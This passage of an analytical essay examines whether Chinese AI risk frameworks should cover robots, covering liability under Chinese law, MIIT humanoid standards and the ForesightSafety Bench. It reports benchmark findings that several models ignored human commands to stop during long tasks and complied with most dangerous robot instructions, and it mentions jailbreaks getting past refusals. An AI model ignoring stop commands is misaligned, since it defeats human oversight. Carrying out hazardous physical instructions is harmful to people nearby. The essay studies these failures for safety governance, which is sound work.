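5. Mitigation. A green-zone model needs only basic safety practices, documentation and some monitoring through whatever feedback reaches the developer. Once the developer learned of the fault it could publish a corrected version. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such a fix works only if the companies using the model choose to install it, so some robots might go on spilling soup for months.
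6. Governance. The developer's risk committee might never hear of the scald, because a company that releases its weights can't see how others use them. The companion asks companies that adapt or deploy models to set up processes of their own, and suggests shared systems for warnings and incidents. With such a system, a report from the first care home could reach the other makers before they adopted the update. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Responsibility for a well-meant modification that goes wrong is hardly clearer.

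A closed model would change the fifth step most. If the robots depended on a model running on the developer's servers, the developer could roll them all back to the previous version at once. That would help only after someone had noticed the fault and traced it to the model. The developer's tests would still not cover handing over soup.

Thousands of separate scalds would be a terrible product failure, but the number of robots alone would not make them a frontier risk, because one scald wouldn't set off another. A single fault that disabled robots hospitals relied on, all on the same night, would be closer to what the framework means by an accident. If an attacker took over the robots and used them to injure people, that would be misuse. The framework names both kinds of danger in general terms, but the laboratory's tests include neither scenario.

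### Two readings of the gap

Concordia AI and its co-authors may have left robots out because they think robots need different rules, or because they limited the frameworks to catastrophic risks from models and took no view on robots.

The limited scope has more written support. The 2025 framework is about severe risks from general-purpose models, and even its accident domain covers only catastrophes. In the companion, Concordia AI says its mission includes global preparedness for "catastrophic risks from frontier AI". An organisation with that mission would leave out a scald for the same reason it would leave out a chatbot's bad cooking advice, so we could not infer its opinion of robots from the omission.

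This explanation accounts for the missing scald but not for the lack of a catastrophic robot scenario, such as an attack on a whole fleet. The usual definition of frontier AI doesn't exclude robots either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists Concordia AI among its authors' affiliations, defines frontier AI as "general-purpose systems capable of performing a wide range of tasks", and a capable enough robot could meet that definition. Concordia AI and its co-authors may have thought robots were still too limited to cause a catastrophe, or started with risks for which tests already existed.

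There is less evidence that Tse and colleagues want different rules for robots. The best hint is the companion guidance they wrote when they saw that version 2.0 assumed more control than developers have over open-weight models. They could write separate guidance for robots too. But the companion kept the six steps and the red lines and changed how developers apply them. If it is a precedent, it supports adapting the framework for robots as much as replacing it.

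Neither the companion nor Concordia AI's newsletter account of the 2025 framework shows which reading is right. Tse and colleagues gave a reason for leaving out loss of control and systemic risks but none for leaving out robots, so the omission may not have been deliberate. Both readings could also be true, since someone who wanted separate rules for robots could still write a framework only for catastrophic risks from models.

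## Separate robot rules or one framework: the arguments and evidence

Concordia AI's frameworks don't cover robots, but other Chinese institutions have had to decide whether to address robots separately or together with other AI. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance includes dangerous instructions to robots in the same benchmark as self-replication and loss of control. MIIT, the industry ministry, is developing standards for humanoid robots alone. The two approaches can coexist, but they are based on different ideas about where the danger comes from.

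### The case for one framework

General-purpose models can now run robots. In *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026), Rachman, Lemon and Brady credit frontier models with an "astonishing ability" to do so. If the same model writes emails in one product and moves an arm in another, a weakness in the model can affect both. Checking for that weakness once, at the model's developer, takes less work than checking in every robot factory. The developer can also retrain the model, while a robot maker that rents it usually can't.

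*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest Chinese example of this approach. Its team includes researchers from the Beijing institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The benchmark divides AI risks into 94 kinds across three tiers. The basic tier includes harmful text and agents that ignore orders. The middle tier puts embodied AI next to scientific misuse, social manipulation, environmental harm, and catastrophic and existential risks. The third tier covers eight industries, such as healthcare and finance.

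Tong and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for focusing on known hazards. One example they give is Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report, which Concordia AI staff contributed to. Tong and colleagues' benchmark shows that developers can test for robot accidents and catastrophes together. However, tests are only one part of a safety framework. The benchmark measures failure rates, and a developer would still have to decide what rate is too high for a robot in a nursery.

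### The case for rules made for robots

A trade publication, Robotics and Automation News, argues that autonomy is half of a robot's risk and the amount of damage it could do is the other half. It compares two fully autonomous machines that could run the same model: a household companion that weighs 10 kilograms and moves slowly, and an industrial humanoid that can lift 50 kilograms and run at 15 kilometres an hour.

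Basic physics supports the argument, because testing the model alone would not reveal how much the two robots differ in the energy they carry when moving. That energy is half a body's mass times the square of its speed. If the companion moves at 2 kilometres an hour and the humanoid weighs 60 kilograms, the humanoid at full speed carries about 520 joules, more than 300 times the companion's roughly 1.5 joules.

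Robotics and Automation News proposes rating robots on two scales, from 0 to 5 for autonomy and from 1 to 3 for potential harm. A robot at the top of both would need duplicate emergency stops, supervised testing and perhaps a ban from public spaces. The article concedes that no manufacturer would volunteer for a public harm rating, because it would frighten buyers.

A robot's risk also depends on where it works. An industrial robot killed a worker at a car-parts plant in Michigan in 2015, and a technician is suing Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc over injuries from a robot arm in 2023. Factories usually keep such machines behind barriers, but humanoids are meant to work beside people, including children and frail adults who can't easily get out of the way.

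### Whether the danger lies in the model or the machine

Some failures clearly come from a robot's hardware. Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of the robot maker Agibot, has said that nearly 80 percent of the industrial tasks that people do well and automation does badly depend heavily on touch. Touch sensors are still a bottleneck, according to Robotics and Automation News. A robot whose fingers can't feel a person's hand could crush it even if the robot's model has learned never to do so.

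Other failures come from the model. A well-built arm with excellent sensors will still carry out a bad plan, such as leaving a hot pan where a toddler can reach it.

Many everyday failures will involve both. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would have to act as intended 99.99 percent of the time. A developer's tests can reduce the number of bad plans, but the robot's success rate depends on the model, sensors, motors and room together, so somebody still has to measure it on the finished robot.

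### Whether safety training on text carries over to movement

Tong and colleagues wrote 3,403 robot scenarios containing dangerous instructions. The scenarios involve contact with people or animals, damage to equipment, hazardous operations such as mixing chemicals, blocked emergency exits, disabled safety systems, unlabelled substances, or invasions of privacy. The researchers gave the scenarios to 22 language models and counted how often each model went along with the instruction.

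They also tested 18 models on requests for harmful text, made both directly and with jailbreaks. In another test, they checked whether models working through long tasks would obey a human command to stop. The table gives failure rates in percent for eight of the models, so lower is safer.

| Model | Harmful text, asked directly | Harmful text, with jailbreaks | Dangerous robot instructions | Commands to stop |
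|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 69 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 12 | 45 | 66 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 65 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 4 | 57 | 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3 | 2 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 33 | 13 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3 | 2 | 12 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | no result | no result | 9 | 100 |

A model's behaviour on text was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the robot scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no harmful text when asked directly, yet it had the worst score of all 22 models on the robot scenarios. The two Gemini Flash models had the second and third highest failure rates on direct text requests, but the second and third lowest on robot instructions. Eighteen of the 22 models complied with more than half of the dangerous instructions.

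Tong and colleagues suspect that safety training has mostly taught models to avoid sensitive words rather than think through consequences. That would fit the gap, because an instruction to set a hot pan on a pile of newspapers contains no forbidden word. The wording of the robot prompts could also explain part of the gap, if some models treated the scenarios as planning exercises. This is worth checking, given the wide range from 9 to 69 percent.

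The results for commands to stop are more worrying. GPT-5.2 had the best robot score but failed the stopping test every time. The stopping test used software tasks, but a robot that does not stop when told to is dangerous even if its plans are sensible. An emergency stop that works independently of the model would avoid the problem, but its design would have to take account of the robot's body, since a two-legged robot that suddenly loses power may fall on someone.

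The experiment tested language models, not vision-language-action models, so the rates measure decisions rather than movements. None of the models is newer than January 2026. Tong and colleagues conclude that models handle physical hazards better than safety rules and social norms, but that conclusion rests on few scenarios. Nearly all the percentages for safety rules are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 scenarios, and those for social norms are consistent with 81 scenarios. Two entries for the stopping test look like fractions printed as percentages. The large gaps are probably real, but the small ones deserve little weight.

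Other benchmarks come closer to testing physical action. Tong and colleagues describe SafeAgentBench and IS-Bench as using simulated environments to track hazards while an agent carries out a task, whereas older tests mainly checked whether it refused a harmful request. Jailbreaks add to the risk, because an attacker who gets past a robot's refusals may get it to do something harmful rather than just produce harmful text.

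These results support including robot scenarios in developers' tests, since text tests would have missed the problem. They also show the danger of relying on a single grade, because the Claude models were among the safest in the benchmark's overall ranking, and a robot maker who looked only at that ranking could have chosen Claude Haiku 4.5. For robots, Tong and colleagues recommend fixed limits and real-time monitors that check each action the model proposes, so even the best Chinese example of a single framework relies on controls outside the model.

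### Whether a framework for catastrophes should cover ordinary injuries

Ordinary injuries are easier to manage than catastrophes because they leave a record. Once enough robots have scalded people, an insurer can estimate how often it happens and set premiums accordingly, which nobody can do for an engineered epidemic. *智能机器人“上岗” 风险该由谁来担* (2026), an article in China Youth Daily (中国青年报), reports that insurance in China now covers some robots working in factories and shares the risk of pilot testing. It also describes customers who are afraid to use robots, afraid of breaking them and unable to pay for damage.

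A risk committee that had to review every minor injury would also have less time for cyberattacks and pathogens, which is a good reason to leave ordinary injuries to product standards and insurance.

The best argument for including small accidents is that one may be the first sign of a large one. In the care-home example, one scald could reveal a fault that thousands of robots share. A developer could collect such reports without setting a red line for scalds. It could also test for robot disasters large enough for its framework to cover, such as an attack on a whole fleet. These steps would modestly extend existing frameworks and leave robot builders to set limits on force and heat.

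### Whether the model developer or the robot maker answers for harm

China has no general AI law, so judges have to apply older laws. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Liability depends on fault unless a law provides otherwise, so the injured person must normally show that somebody was careless. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what the developer did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it. They should also distinguish between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones, when they divide responsibility among developers, providers and users.

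In *规则转译* (2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability. The injured person then has to show a defect rather than carelessness. Generative AI mostly produces information and doesn't injure anyone directly, so the fault rule normally applies to it. Humanoids seem to fit the description of a physical product as well as self-driving cars do, though Sun doesn't mention them.

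On that reading, the scalded resident would have the easiest claim against the robot maker. The model developer's liability is less clear, because its model is software that caused a burn through someone else's product. If a court treated the model as a separate service, the resident would have to show that the developer was careless, which would be difficult if the developer had only published the weights.

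Open-source release might further protect the developer. Shen Weixing, a law scholar at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster that the guidance exempts open-source developers because they give their work away and can't control later uses (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026). But the court's summary lists open-source liability under intellectual property, so the exemption may not apply to an injury such as a burn.

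Shen said that in accidents involving assisted driving, the driver, producer and seller each pay according to their responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine their shares. A court could divide responsibility similarly among a care home, a robot maker and a model developer. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee wanted developers and providers to take more responsibility for the safety of their products and services.

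Evidence will often decide these cases. Sun notes that a court may presume the other side's claim is true if a company refuses, without good reason, to hand over electronic data it controls. A robot's logs could show whether the fault lay in the movement the model chose or in how the motor carried it out.

### What China is doing

Most of the new measures are specific to robots. In late February 2026 MIIT published a standard system for humanoids and embodied intelligence. Robotics and Automation News describes three levels of safety in it:

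- Hardware, including emergency stops, protection against overheating, and limits on force.
- Behaviour. A robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation should default to a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms.
- Ethics and operation, with guidelines on when a robot may decide for itself and when a person has to step in.

This is strong support for robot rules. The system came from a committee of more than 120 people, whose deputy directors include Peng and Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing. They know the machines well, but they also have an interest in rules their own products can meet.

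In August MIIT proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 and having more than 200 companies put them into practice. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists safety governance, capability grading, unique identifiers and assessments of social impact among the subjects. The number of standards is a poor measure of how safe the robots will be, because the proposal also covers terminology and interfaces.

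The science ministry took a broader approach in its ethics guidelines for robot research, released on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can pause, adjust or end a robot's operation. The ministry has turned human control, a general AI principle, into a design requirement for robots.

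Two days later MIIT opened consultation on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, with comments due by 9 December. The ethics standard attracted the most attention. It would require humanoids to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, and users to agree before any intimate contact (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). A tamper-proof identifier would help investigators trace responsibility for an incident. UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard.

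Much of the planned ethics standard for humanoid robots covers general AI concerns and would suit a companion chatbot just as well. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua report (周 and 张, 2026), mentions encryption of biometric data, time limits on keeping data and a ban on encouraging emotional dependence. Protection from crushing or electric shock would come mainly from the planned standards on mechanical and electrical safety. Another of the nine planned standards, on data recording, could provide the logs a court would need. All nine are still proposals to write a standard, so nobody can yet judge how strict the limits will be.

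The court's guidance supports treating physical products differently from text generators, but it relies on ordinary product law and creates no special rules for robots. China's approval process for public chatbots comes closest to extending general AI rules to robots, though it would mostly check their speech rather than their movement.

It is unclear whether Concordia AI has commented on any of these measures. No newsletter title from the months of the August proposal and the court's guidance mentions robots, although the issues themselves could still discuss them. The humanoid standard system also comes from a different committee than the AI standards Concordia AI has followed.
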